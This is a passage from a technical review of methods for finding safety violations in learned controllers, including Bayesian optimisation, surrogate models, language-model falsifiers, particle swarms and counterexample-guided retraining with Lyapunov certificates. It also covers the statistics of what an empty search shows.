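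None of the four methods found a violation in any of its 30 searches on the three learned controllers for a chemical reactor or the three for a steam condenser. These controllers may be safe for all permitted inputs, or the searches may all have missed failures. The benchmark did not include a particle swarm. With 300 simulations, a swarm of 20 particles would have had only 15 rounds, and a swarm of 50 only six.

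### Bayesian optimisation against random sampling

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling on 20 controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They took a safe run, changed the state slightly at some step, and let the controller continue from there. For each state along the run, Bayesian optimisation simulated 10 random changes and then 30 that it selected. A run of 1,000 steps therefore took 40,000 simulations, the same number as random sampling.

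One task was an F-16 fighter jet whose controller has to keep it level and within its flight limits. The starting state could vary in seven quantities, including airspeed, altitude and roll. The table gives the percentage of simulations that became unsafe for five of the controllers:

| Controller | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.01 | 2.60 |
| Helicopter | 0.00 | 0.26 |
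| Pendulum | 0.03 | 8.72 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| Hopper robot, trained with TRPO | 1.71 | 1.97 |

Bayesian optimisation had the higher percentage for all 20 controllers. For the F-16, random sampling would need about 10,000 simulations on average to find one failure. The results for the walking robots are less informative, because Xiong and colleagues increased the permitted changes until 1,000 random simulations found a failure for every controller of the same robot.

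The Humanoid has more variables than Bayesian optimisation handles well. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran a first search over all of them and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell safe from unsafe runs. They then repeated the search with only the nine variables that were most useful for this classification. A swarm search could select variables the same way, but this method can miss a variable that matters only for failures the first search didn't find.

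The percentage of unsafe simulations is not the best measure for falsification, because a method can raise it by repeating almost identical failures. A tester also needs to know how many simulations each search took to find its first failure.

Yancosek and Baheri use the same measure to compare Bayesian optimisation, CMA-ES and BEACON, which combines the two. BEACON fits its statistical model inside a small region and uses the best five of 20 trials there to place the next region. When a learned controller had to drive a simulated car out of a valley, 83 per cent of BEACON's simulations were violations, compared with 81 per cent for Bayesian optimisation, both with a budget of 500 simulations. CMA-ES reached 87 per cent but used an average of 4,788 simulations.

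CMA-ES had no limit on its simulations, so the comparison shows little about which method is most efficient. Some of the problems may also have been too easy. Given 100 simulations of the neural magnet controller, Bayesian optimisation produced violations in almost 80 per cent of them, so the first violation must have come within about 21 simulations on average. The first 20 simulations used random samples, so random sampling alone would often have been enough to find a violation.

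### Making use of the network

Running the neural network can take up much of a simulation's time. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes Synthify, a tool that first builds a small program of one or a few linear rules to imitate the network. It then searches by simulated annealing, using this program in place of the network. If the requirement has several parts joined by "and", Synthify usually works on the most promising part but sometimes picks one at random.

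Shi, Yang and colleagues tested a method that runs simulated annealing on an imitation of the controller's neural network and chooses which parts of the requirements to target. They used eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With the same number of search attempts, the method's success rate was 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool. It found a first violation 12.8 times as fast and found violations of more parts of the requirements. These results do not show that simulated annealing is better than a swarm, because the imitation and the choice of parts would work with other searches. A failure found with the imitation needs checking with the real network.

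Another approach uses neuron activity inside the network to guide the search. *FalsifAI*, by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, keeps a queue of input signals and gives priority to those that make the network behave in new ways. It counts three kinds of new behaviour: a neuron's output is high at some moment, stays high for a minimum time, or rises or falls in a certain way. The search then starts from these signals and lowers the safety margin. Coverage guidance can help where the margin is flat, because two runs with the same margin may activate different neurons.

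FalsifAI clearly did better than Breach and S-TaLiRo on 18 neural controllers for cruise control, fuel control and an electrical power converter. It did not always do better than a version of itself that rewarded new regions of the input space instead of new neuron activity, so part of the benefit may come from spreading the trials out. This needs no access to the network, and a swarm can do it with species or restarts.

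Mosaic is a tool that looks for suspicious regions before searching them closely. According to its results page, *rq3 falsification*, it performed best on 13 of 16 problems with learned controllers. On some of the other three, a version of Mosaic that explored at random did better.

### Searching a surrogate model

With a surrogate model, most of the search takes very little computation, because the slow simulator only has to supply training data and confirm failures. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried two kinds of surrogate. The first is a neural network that predicts the state of the system at any time. Adversarial attacks such as PGD search this network for an input that leads to a failure, and the simulator then checks that input. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the failure, the program excludes the input and continues searching.

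The second kind is a decision tree that predicts the safety margin from the input. Each path through the tree ends in a predicted margin, and the conditions along the path describe a box of inputs. The program selects the boxes with negative predicted margins or, if there are none, the box with the predicted margin closest to zero. It then runs simulations on random inputs from the selected boxes and can retrain the tree with the results.

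The tree found violations in 33 of 37 problems and the neural network in 14, partly because the network could not handle many of the requirements. In an F-16 problem, the tree needed about 400 simulations to find the first violation and only about 100 more to reach 50. But those 50 may be very similar, because they can come from the same box of the input space. The problems also do not include a learned controller in a closed loop.

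Building a surrogate wastes simulations if failures are common. Nine per cent of random runs violated one requirement about gear changes, so random sampling would need 11 simulations on average to find a violation. The tree needed 58, most of them for its training data. Kundu and colleagues report the share of random runs that fail as a measure of each problem's difficulty, which makes such cases easy to spot.

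Another surrogate method, FReaK, has stronger results on learned controllers. It approximates the system by a linear model in a larger set of variables, calculates which states this model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to choose the most dangerous input. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the latest ARCH-COMP competition. FReaK was the best competition tool on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues take from it. None of the competition tools they list is based on a particle swarm.

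### Language models as falsifiers

In September 2026 Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a language model as the search method. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the ten most recent trials, each with its margin, samples of the output signal and the critical time. The model then generates one new input, which the simulator runs.

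The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and allowed at most 100 simulations per search, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten searches. It could infer from the names alone that full throttle and no brake would make a car exceed its speed limit, which a swarm has to find by trial and error.

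It did much worse on most of the problems with learned controllers. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those searches:

| Learned controller and requirement | FReaK | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Magnet, NNβ | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet, NNx | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
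| Steam condenser | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The language model did worse than random sampling on NN, even though random sampling usually needed fewer than 100 simulations. The model's surprising success on NNx may have little to do with understanding the system. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also found a violation on its first try when the prompt contained no names, requirement or output signals. An obvious first guess, such as setting every input to a limit, may have been enough. Adding a few such inputs to a swarm's random starting positions would take almost no extra computation.

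A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per trial on the automatic-transmission problems. On one of them it needed 3.3 trials on average, or about 4.5 minutes. Random sampling needed 74 simulations, which would take 2.5 minutes at two seconds each. If a simulation takes an hour, however, the time spent running the language model hardly matters. Larger models did better in most of the tests, so newer models will probably need fewer trials.

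### Where particle swarms are missing

None of these comparisons on learned controllers includes a particle swarm. Phan and colleagues used one on a hand-written rover controller but did not compare it with another method. Klischat and Althoff compared a swarm with differential evolution, but their traffic search did not include a controller. SobolBox competed against tools that use PGD, but on networks outside a closed loop.

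Finding violations in those isolated networks does not require a swarm either. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) tested 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks against ten requirements. Its method draws random inputs, selects the best few, and narrows the range of one randomly chosen variable to exclude worse ones. It found a violation in every case that other tools had reported as unsafe, usually faster than two tools built for proofs. The study did not test whether plain random sampling would have been enough.

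It is therefore unknown whether a swarm finds failures of learned controllers more reliably than CMA-ES or Nelder–Mead. CMA-ES has a longer record in this field and copes better with variables that have to change together, but a swarm is easier to divide into groups that look for different failures. If each simulation takes minutes, the results of FReaK and Bayesian optimisation are a good reason to try a model-based method first.

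### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

In Song and colleagues' experiment, every method missed violations that another method found, which illustrates that different searches suit different problems. Song and colleagues write that these results prove the no-free-lunch theorem, but an experiment on nine systems cannot prove a theorem about all possible score functions. The theorem also makes a different claim, that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over those functions.

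David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 that all searches that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over every possible score function. For example, if exactly one of four possible inputs causes a crash, and each is equally likely to be the one, any such search finds it after 2.5 trials on average, regardless of the order in which it tries them. Earlier margins cannot help because, across all possible score functions, the margin at one input carries no information about the margin at any other.

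If a car braking from 21 m/s stops 3 m short of an obstacle, it will probably stop at a similar distance from the obstacle when braking from 21.1 m/s. Swarm search, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation exploit this regularity in different ways, so one of them can consistently outperform another, or random sampling, on a particular class of controllers.

The theorem does rule out a universal ranking. A claim that a swarm is better than CMA-ES must be based on some property of the problems, such as how smooth the margin is or how many separate regions contain failures. Results for one magnet controller need not apply to a car that drives from camera images. When testers know little about the margin, they can split their simulations evenly between two different searches. This wastes at most half the simulations and protects the testers if one method fails completely, as CMA-ES did on one cruise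 controller and simulated annealing did on another.

### A fair test

A fair comparison gives every method the same controller, safety margin, input limits and input parametrisation. The parametrisations differed in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), where CMA-ES could choose any value within the limits at 30 control points, while the new method chose among only four input values. CMA-ES therefore had a much larger space to search, but it could also reach some violations that the new method could not.

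In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of evaluations, including those used to train a surrogate, estimate gradients or tune settings. The results should also include running time, because a language model or a Gaussian process may take longer to choose an input than the simulator takes to run it.

Comparing search methods requires many repeated searches because chance has a large effect on the results. If 5 of 10 searches succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 24 to 76 per cent. For 15 of 30 it is 33 to 67 per cent, and for 50 of 100 it is 40 to 60 per cent. The competition usually runs ten searches per problem, which is enough to detect only large differences between methods.

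Success rates and simulation counts also have to be read together. The average number of simulations usually covers only successful searches, so a method that succeeds quickly or not at all looks better than it is. If a search succeeds with probability $p$, needs $\bar S$ simulations when it does, and otherwise uses up its budget $B$, then a tester who restarts it until it succeeds needs on average

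$$\bar S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B$$

For the cruise controller trained with TD3, successful searches averaged 31 simulations with CMA-ES and 108 with Nelder–Mead. But CMA-ES failed almost half the time, so if searches were restarted after 300 simulations, it would need about 293 on average to find an unsafe input, compared with about 168 for Nelder–Mead. If all 16 successful CMA-ES searches finished within 100 simulations, restarting after 100 would reduce its average to about 118. The ranking can depend on the simulation limit, so a comparison should report success rates at several limits.

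Every comparison should include random sampling, both as a competing method and as a measure of how hard each problem is. It found a violation in all ten searches on 12 of the 21 competition requirements above. On those 12, another method can save simulations but won't find violations that random sampling would miss. The six requirements on which random sampling never succeeded are a better test of whether guidance helps, and the language model solved three of them reliably. Three of the six, the two harder magnet requirements and the steam condenser, involve learned controllers and would be good first problems for a swarm. The comparison should include CMA-ES, FReaK and random sampling, with at least 30 searches for each.

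## Using the failures found to retrain the controller

Once a search has found inputs that make a controller fail, developers can retrain the controller with those inputs included. One round is rarely enough, so developers alternate between searching and training. For example, the smaller motorway network of Prebet and colleagues still caused crashes on thousands of inputs after training on many more emergency stops.

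### The training loop

Researchers call this procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It usually goes as follows.

1. Train the controller on an initial set of situations.
2. Keep the controller fixed and search for counterexamples.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training set and train again on the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing.
5. Run a program that tries to prove that no counterexample exists. If it finds one, add it to the training set and return to step 3.

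A particle swarm can do the search in step 2. If it misses a violation, the proof in step 5 fails and the loop continues, so the miss delays the result but does not let an unsafe controller through. Without step 5, a violation that the search misses can remain in the final controller.

A developer who knows that a run failed may still not know which command to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) points out that the dangerous command may have come many steps before the violation. If the braking car reaches a gap of 30 m at 25 m/s, it will crash whatever the controller does next, so training has to change the controller's earlier commands. Much of the research on this loop of finding failures and retraining avoids the problem by using a condition that a program can check at each state separately.

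### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state of the plant a number that behaves like energy. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare it to the energy of a system that keeps losing energy and so eventually comes to rest. The function is zero at the target state $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and must fall along every run until the plant reaches the target:

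$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad \dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, \pi(x)) < 0 \qquad \text{for } x \ne x^*$$

Here $f(x, \pi(x))$ is the rate at which the state changes under the controller's command $\pi(x)$. If these conditions hold throughout the region where $V(x) \le c$, a run that starts there can never leave, because $V$ would have to rise above $c$. If the region also contains no unsafe state, every run that starts in it is safe.

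For example, let $z$ be the distance of a levitated ball from its target, scaled so that the permitted range is −1 to 1. In a much simplified model, the ball drifts away faster the further it is from the target, so $\dot z = z + u$. The controller commands $u = -0.8\tanh(3z)$, and $V = z^2$, so $\dot V = 2z(z+u)$. To leave some room for error, the developer requires $\dot V \le -0.01z^2$ and uses the size of the violation as the score:

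| State $z$ | Command $u$ | $\dot z$ | $\dot V$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.72 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.78 | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.79 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At 0.9 the command is too weak and the ball moves away from the target. If the electromagnet can produce commands up to 1.2, retraining can fix this by making the controller output a stronger command.

A violation can come from a badly trained $V$ rather than a faulty controller. $V$ is usually a second neural network that developers train together with the controller. It may rise even while the controller brings the ball back safely, and changing $V$ is then enough to remove the violation.

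### Three ways to find violations

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) uses an early version of this loop, in which the program that attempts the proof also finds all the new counterexamples. Such programs can be slow, so later methods search for counterexamples with PGD first. *PolarNet* (2026) describes PGD as an approximate search that makes training more efficient.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, add a particle swarm. They assume that developers know which terms can appear in the plant's equation and estimate the coefficients from measurements. They then train two small networks, one for the controller and one for $V$. Each network subtracts its own output at the target, so both are exactly zero there. The score of a state $z$ adds up the violations of the two conditions:

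$$L(z) = \gamma_1 \max\bigl(0,\ \varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2 - V(z)\bigr) + \gamma_2 \max\bigl(0,\ \dot V(z) + \varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the two conditions, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Training lowers the average score over the training set. With both networks fixed, the swarm here searches for states that maximise the score.

Hu and colleagues describe three searchers: PGD, a standard particle swarm whose particles are states of the plant, and a generator network. The generator is trained to turn random numbers into states with higher scores. Developers can use any one of them or combine several.

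Hu and colleagues say they include the swarm because it needs no derivative. Saturated activations such as tanh can make gradients vanish, and the penalties in the score have corners. The point about vanishing gradients is sound, but the point about corners is weaker. The score is exactly zero wherever the conditions hold with the required margin, so the swarm cannot rank points there either. In the table above, 0.5 and 0.7 both score zero, although 0.7 is closer to a violation. Searching on $\dot V + \varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2$ without the maximum would give −0.22 and −0.10, which would help both PGD and the swarm.

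### The levitated ball and two other examples

Hu and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated plants. The first was the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, which the controller had to bring to rest. They used only PGD to search, with 60 steps of 0.04 in each search and every state variable scaled from −1 to 1.

The second example combined PGD with a particle swarm. An electromagnet had to hold an iron ball at an air gap of 7 mm, starting from gaps within 1.5 mm of that. A final tanh kept the voltage within 2 V of its normal value. Because this can make gradients vanish, Hu and colleagues added the swarm. It had 1,000 particles and ran for 60 steps with $w = 0.5$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, the same settings as in the earlier worked update.

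Each swarm search therefore made about 60,000 evaluations. Each evaluation only computes the outputs of the two networks, the slope of $V$ and the plant's equation at one state, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each one required a two-second simulation instead, the search would take 33 hours on one machine, so a crash test that has to simulate whole runs could not use such a large swarm in every round of training.

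In both examples, 30 per cent of the starting states lay close to the surface of a small ball around the target. The conditions are hard to prove there because $V$ and its rate of change are both close to zero. For the magnet, the ball had a radius of 0.04 in scaled units. A particle placed uniformly at random would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of starting within 0.08 units of the target.

The third example was a pendulum that the controller had to balance upright. The plant's equation was estimated from measurements that contained errors, so the conditions had to hold for every equation compatible with those measurements. PGD was again the only search method. None of the examples used the generator network.

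### Proof with dReal

When the search finds no more violations, the solver dReal checks the condition on whole boxes of states at once. For each box, it computes a range that is certain to contain every value of $\dot V$. If the whole range is negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the solver splits the box and checks each part.

In the simplified example, for all states from 0.4 to 0.6, the command lies between −0.76 and −0.67, so $\dot z$ lies between −0.36 and −0.07, and $\dot V$ between −0.43 and −0.05. One calculation therefore proves the condition for infinitely many states. For states from 0 to 0.2, the same method gives a range for $\dot z$ from −0.43 to 0.2. This range includes positive values, although the ball actually moves towards the target from every state in the box except zero. Splitting the box does not help, because the part that touches zero always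 has the same problem.

dReal stops splitting when a box becomes narrower than a set tolerance, and reports that box as a possible violation. This can be a false alarm, so Hu and colleagues sample states around the box and add only real violations to the training set.

They exclude the ball around the target from dReal's task and check it separately. Inside it, they approximate the closed loop by a linear system, show that this system returns to the target, and calculate how large the ball can be before the curvature of the real system could upset the result:

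| | Lorenz system | Levitated ball | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | PGD | PGD and swarm | PGD |
| State variables | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Neurons in each network's hidden layer | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Radius excluded from dReal | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Largest radius the local check allows | 0.83 | 0.062 | 0.21 |

dReal confirmed the conditions outside the excluded ball in all three examples. Inside it there is a small gap in the argument, because Hu and colleagues take the largest curvature among many sampled states instead of proving an upper limit. For the levitated ball, the check would fail if the true curvature were more than about 54 per cent higher than the sampled value. That is unlikely for a smooth system in such a small region, but it means that the guarantee near the target is not a complete proof.

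### What the swarm added

The experiments do not show whether the swarm helped. Hu and colleagues did not train the magnet controller with PGD alone, and they do not report how many counterexamples each search method found, how many rounds training took or how long it lasted. The Lorenz example did not use a swarm, but it also had a different plant and no limit on the command, so comparing the two examples cannot isolate the swarm's effect.

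PGD also did much more of the searching than the swarm. It started from 100 batches of states. If these batches had 300 states each, like the training batches, PGD evaluated about 1.8 million states per search, 30 times as many as the swarm. The initial training set already contained 15,000 random states from a space of only three dimensions, so the loop might well have succeeded in some rounds without either search method.

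A useful test would train the same controller from the same starting weights, separately using random sampling, PGD, a swarm, and PGD plus a swarm to find failures. Since dReal catches violations that the search misses, the main measure should be the total time until a proof succeeds, over many repetitions.

### When proofs become the bottleneck

All three plants have only two or three state variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that solvers such as dReal typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics cards. Like those solvers, the paper's verifier computes bounds and splits boxes, but it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

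Training on individual counterexamples removes violations at those points, but the bounds over whole boxes of states may remain too loose for a quick proof, so better search does not necessarily make the proof easier. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training on the bounds themselves. The method divides the state space into boxes, lowers the worst possible violation in each, and splits the boxes that remain difficult. It still uses PGD to remove obvious violations early.

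They compared it with *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which trains on counterexamples. On a simulated drone whose controller had to estimate part of the state, the proof took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region from which the drone was guaranteed to return to its target was 164 times larger. The faster proof reused the boxes from training. Without them, it had not finished after 12 hours. Even the larger region filled only about 0.1 per cent of the state space under study.

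### Passing only the search used in training

A controller can learn to handle the failures that one search method tends to find but remain weak elsewhere. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reported this for learned adversaries, which are networks trained to disturb a controller. New adversaries could exploit controllers trained against a single adversary, while those trained against a varied group withstood them. Fan and colleagues' experiment with a drone in a corridor suggests the same, because training against other attacks left the drone less safe under their own than no special training did.

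Neither experiment used a particle swarm, but a swarm is likely to cause a similar problem because its particles gather around the best position. Hu and colleagues add every violating position to the training set, so one search of 60,000 positions could add far more states than the initial 15,000, and many of the added states could be nearly identical. Because training lowers the average score, this crowded region would then outweigh the rest. Developers can limit the effect by keeping only a few states from each region or by dividing the swarm into species.

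Using several searchers also helps. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes training against a pool that includes earlier versions of the attacker. For the final test, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains three kinds of attack separately against each controller and reports the worst result. Developers who train with a swarm should reserve at least one other search method for the final test.

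### Old failures return

Retraining changes weights that affect many situations at once, so correcting one failure can cause another. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues measured this on two simulated systems in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023). An underwater vehicle had to stay within a range of distances from a pipe, and a car had to drive out of a valley. The researchers divided the starting states into small regions and used simulated annealing to change the network's weights.

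One version ignored the regions that a verifier had already proved safe or successful. The other rejected any change that made a sampled run from a protected region fail:

| | Underwater vehicle: regions repaired | Proofs lost | Valley car: regions repaired | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| Protected | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

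Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number by about a third for the car. A lost proof does not always mean a new failure, because the verifier cannot prove every safe region safe. A region counted as repaired when all 100 sampled starts succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. Lu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which repaired nothing because every step size they tried broke a protected start.

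Keeping old counterexamples in the training set reduces the risk that the controller will fail on them again, but does not remove it. Developers should also store starts that the controller already handles well and rerun them all after each round of retraining. With 1,000 stored starts and two-second simulations, this takes 33 minutes on one machine. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) goes further by requiring recorded successful runs to remain exactly the same. It uses the original controller by default and switches to learned corrections only in recognised situations.

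### Performance drops

Retraining for safety can also make a controller worse at its task. Kresse and colleagues trained controllers to follow another car without hitting it, then continued training for 200,000 steps with a method that rewards meeting the safety requirement. In some runs the reward fell substantially, and none of the controllers was safe in every test run.

Fine-tuning on counterexamples led to proofs when the method also took into account the states from which a crash was unavoidable. However, it changed about 97 per cent of the behaviour of one type of controller and 48 per cent of another's, even though the training data included safe examples from the original controller. Many of the changes to the second type were small.

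Their own method, ReachECO, works backwards from a failed proof to find an earlier command that would prevent the violation. It changes the controller only in the small regions of states where necessary. Given the same knowledge about unavoidable crashes, it changed about 8 per cent of the behaviour. Without that knowledge, it changed 13 per cent, still obtained proofs for all five controllers, and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. But it only works on controllers that give one fixed command in each of a finite number of regions, and the experiments had few state variables.

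The strength of the disturbances used for retraining also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some disturbances make a task impossible even for the best controller, so training on them teaches it little. Training with attacks adjusted to how critical the current state is gave better robustness and normal performance than training with attacks of a fixed strength. A swarm that always looks for the worst input has the same weakness as a strong fixed attack, so developers should remove inputs that no controller could survive before adding the rest to the training set.

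## What swarm search can and cannot show in a safety test

Developers usually stop retraining when the search no longer finds failures. At that point the controller may be safe, or the search may be missing the failures that remain. By contrast, a crash that happens again when the tester repeats the run shows that the controller can fail, however many other runs succeed. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for ordinary programs, where a successful proof gives a guarantee that no set of tests can match, while a failed test gives the programmer direct evidence of what is wrong.

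### How much an empty search is worth

For random sampling, a tester can calculate what an empty result means: 5,000 uniform samples have only a 39 per cent chance of hitting a failure region that fills one ten-thousandth of the input space. The calculation also works in reverse. If $N$ independent samples contain no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the failing share of the space is below

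$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

which is 0.06 per cent for 5,000 samples. No such formula exists for a swarm, because each position depends on earlier results. Its chance of success depends on how the safety margin slopes around the failure.

With a gap of 52.075 m and initial speeds from 5 to 25 m/s, the car that always brakes at 6 m/s² crashes only above 24.998 m/s, in the top ten-thousandth of the speed range. The margin shrinks steadily as the initial speed rises towards that value, so the particles move towards it. If the program moves any particle that overshoots 25 m/s back to that limit, the first one to overshoot produces a crash. A swarm of 50 particles would almost certainly need far fewer than 5,000 simulations.

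Now suppose the gap is 60 m and the controller has a fault that stops it from braking when the initial speed is between 8.000 and 8.002 m/s. This band is just as narrow, but outside it the margin is lowest at 25 m/s, where the car stops 7.9 m short of the obstacle, so the swarm gathers there. The 50 random starting positions have a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting the band, and the later rounds add little to that. Random sampling still has a 39 per cent chance of hitting it. A tester who spends half the budget on random samples has a 22 per cent chance of finding such a fault.

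Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots for rationality and determinacy. Rationality means that an autopilot that passes a difficult test also passes easier ones. Determinacy means that if it completes a manoeuvre from one state, it also completes it from every later state in that run. Most of the autopilots lacked these properties. Without rationality, stopping safely from a 20 m gap is only weak evidence that a controller will stop safely from a 30 m gap. A deterministic controller without memory always has determinacy, because restarting it from a later state reproduces the rest of the run. For other controllers, the tester has to test those later states separately.

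The steam condenser with a neural controller shows that a search that finds no violation can be misleading. The tool FReaK and the gradient-assisted searches of Yaghoubi and Fainekos showed that this controller can violate its pressure requirement. FReaK did not take part in the 2026 competition, where every search reported for this controller found no violation, including random searches with up to 1,500 simulations each (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Anyone who saw only the 2026 results could have concluded that the controller was safe.

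Results also varied widely on the harder version of the requirement for the neural magnet controller. With prescribed input signals, random sampling found a violation in four of ten searches, a form of Bayesian optimisation in none, and a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 in all ten. The Bayesian method used one budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on the same system, which may explain why it found no violations.

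One participating tool, Part-X, is designed to make searches that find no violation more informative. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of the margin in each, and estimates upper and lower limits, at 95 per cent confidence, for the share of the space that fails. For one requirement on a chain of five cars, both limits were zero, even though Part-X had found violations in all ten of its searches with prescribed inputs. The failing region was probably too small for the model to represent. Such limits are reliable only if the model is accurate, whereas the $3/N$ rule needs no model of the margin.

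### Repeated searches and planted failures

A tester can measure how well a search works by planting a known failure. One way is to add a few lines of code that release the brakes for a chosen range of speeds and gaps. An older version of the controller with a known fault is more realistic. If one search finds the planted failure with probability 0.3, then ten independent searches all miss it with probability

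$$(1 - 0.3)^{10} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent. Thirteen searches bring this below 1 per cent. The searches must use different random numbers, because repeating a search with the same seed only reproduces its result.

The tester also has to estimate the probability that a single search finds the planted failure. If 9 of 30 trial searches find it, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 48 per cent. The probability that ten searches all miss the failure is 16 per cent at the lower end of that interval and 0.15 per cent at the upper end.

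The success rate for one planted failure does not apply to a failure of a different kind. If a search has only a 1 per cent chance of finding some other fault, ten searches will miss it 90 per cent of the time. Averaging over several planted failures can hide this problem. If a search finds each of half the failures with probability 0.6 and can never find the others, its average success rate is 0.3, but about half of the failures remain undiscovered even after ten searches. Testers should therefore plant failures with different locations, sizes and slopes, and report the success rate for each.

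### Crash rates in use

The share of a swarm's particles that end in crashes depends on the search settings, so a share of 60 per cent does not mean that the controller crashes in 60 per cent of journeys. Yan and colleagues found that InterFuser's accident rate was almost five times as high when the swarm searched only for danger as when it searched for ordinary traffic.

To estimate a failure rate in use, the tester needs a probability density $p(x)$ that describes how often each situation occurs. Drawing situations from $p$ works but wastes most simulations if failures are rare. Importance sampling draws them from another density $g$, which favours dangerous situations, and corrects for this with a weight:

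$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\rho(x_i) < 0]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the estimated failure rate, and the factor before the fraction is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the car that brakes at 6 m/s² always starts 40 m from the obstacle, and its initial speed in use follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. The car crashes from speeds above 21.9 m/s, which occur about once in 3,600 runs, so 5,000 ordinary samples would include only one or two crashes. If the tester instead centres the distribution on 22 m/s, about half the simulations end in a crash. A crash from 22 m/s then counts as 0.0022 of a crash, and one from 24 m/s as 0.00007. With 1,000 simulations, the standard error is about 6 per cent of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 940,000 simulations for the same precision.

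A swarm can help choose $g$ because its counterexamples show where to concentrate the samples. The particles are unsuitable as samples because the probability density of their positions is hard to calculate. If the swarm finds only one of two failure regions, the estimate will probably be too low. Drawing a tenth of the samples from $p$ limits every weight to 10 and gives some chance of sampling the missed region, but the samples may still miss a rare failure.

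Sometimes $p$ has no useful meaning, as when an attacker manipulates a sensor. The attacker chooses the most harmful change rather than a typical one, so the worst case matters more than an average rate. For wind or ordinary traffic, a very unlikely crash may be acceptable, so the tester needs both the counterexample and an estimate of how often such situations occur.

### When a counterexample is valid

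A negative margin in a simulator shows only that the simulated controller fails in the simulated world. The failure may disappear in a more accurate simulator. In the worked swarm update, for example, the crash from 22 m/s had a margin of −0.3 m. If the simulator's stopping distances are uncertain by half a metre, that margin is too small to establish that a crash would occur. The violations that Yaghoubi and Fainekos found in the steam condenser averaged only −0.002, so confirming them requires an even more accurate simulation.

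The way the simulator handles time can change the result. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a neural controller that must keep a pendulum's angle within a certain range. Three tools proved that it does so when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and the pendulum moves continuously in between. Another tool let the command change continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues modelled the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds and also found a violation. A digital controller normally holds each command until the next one, so the first version is the most realistic, and the violations in the other two are probably artefacts.

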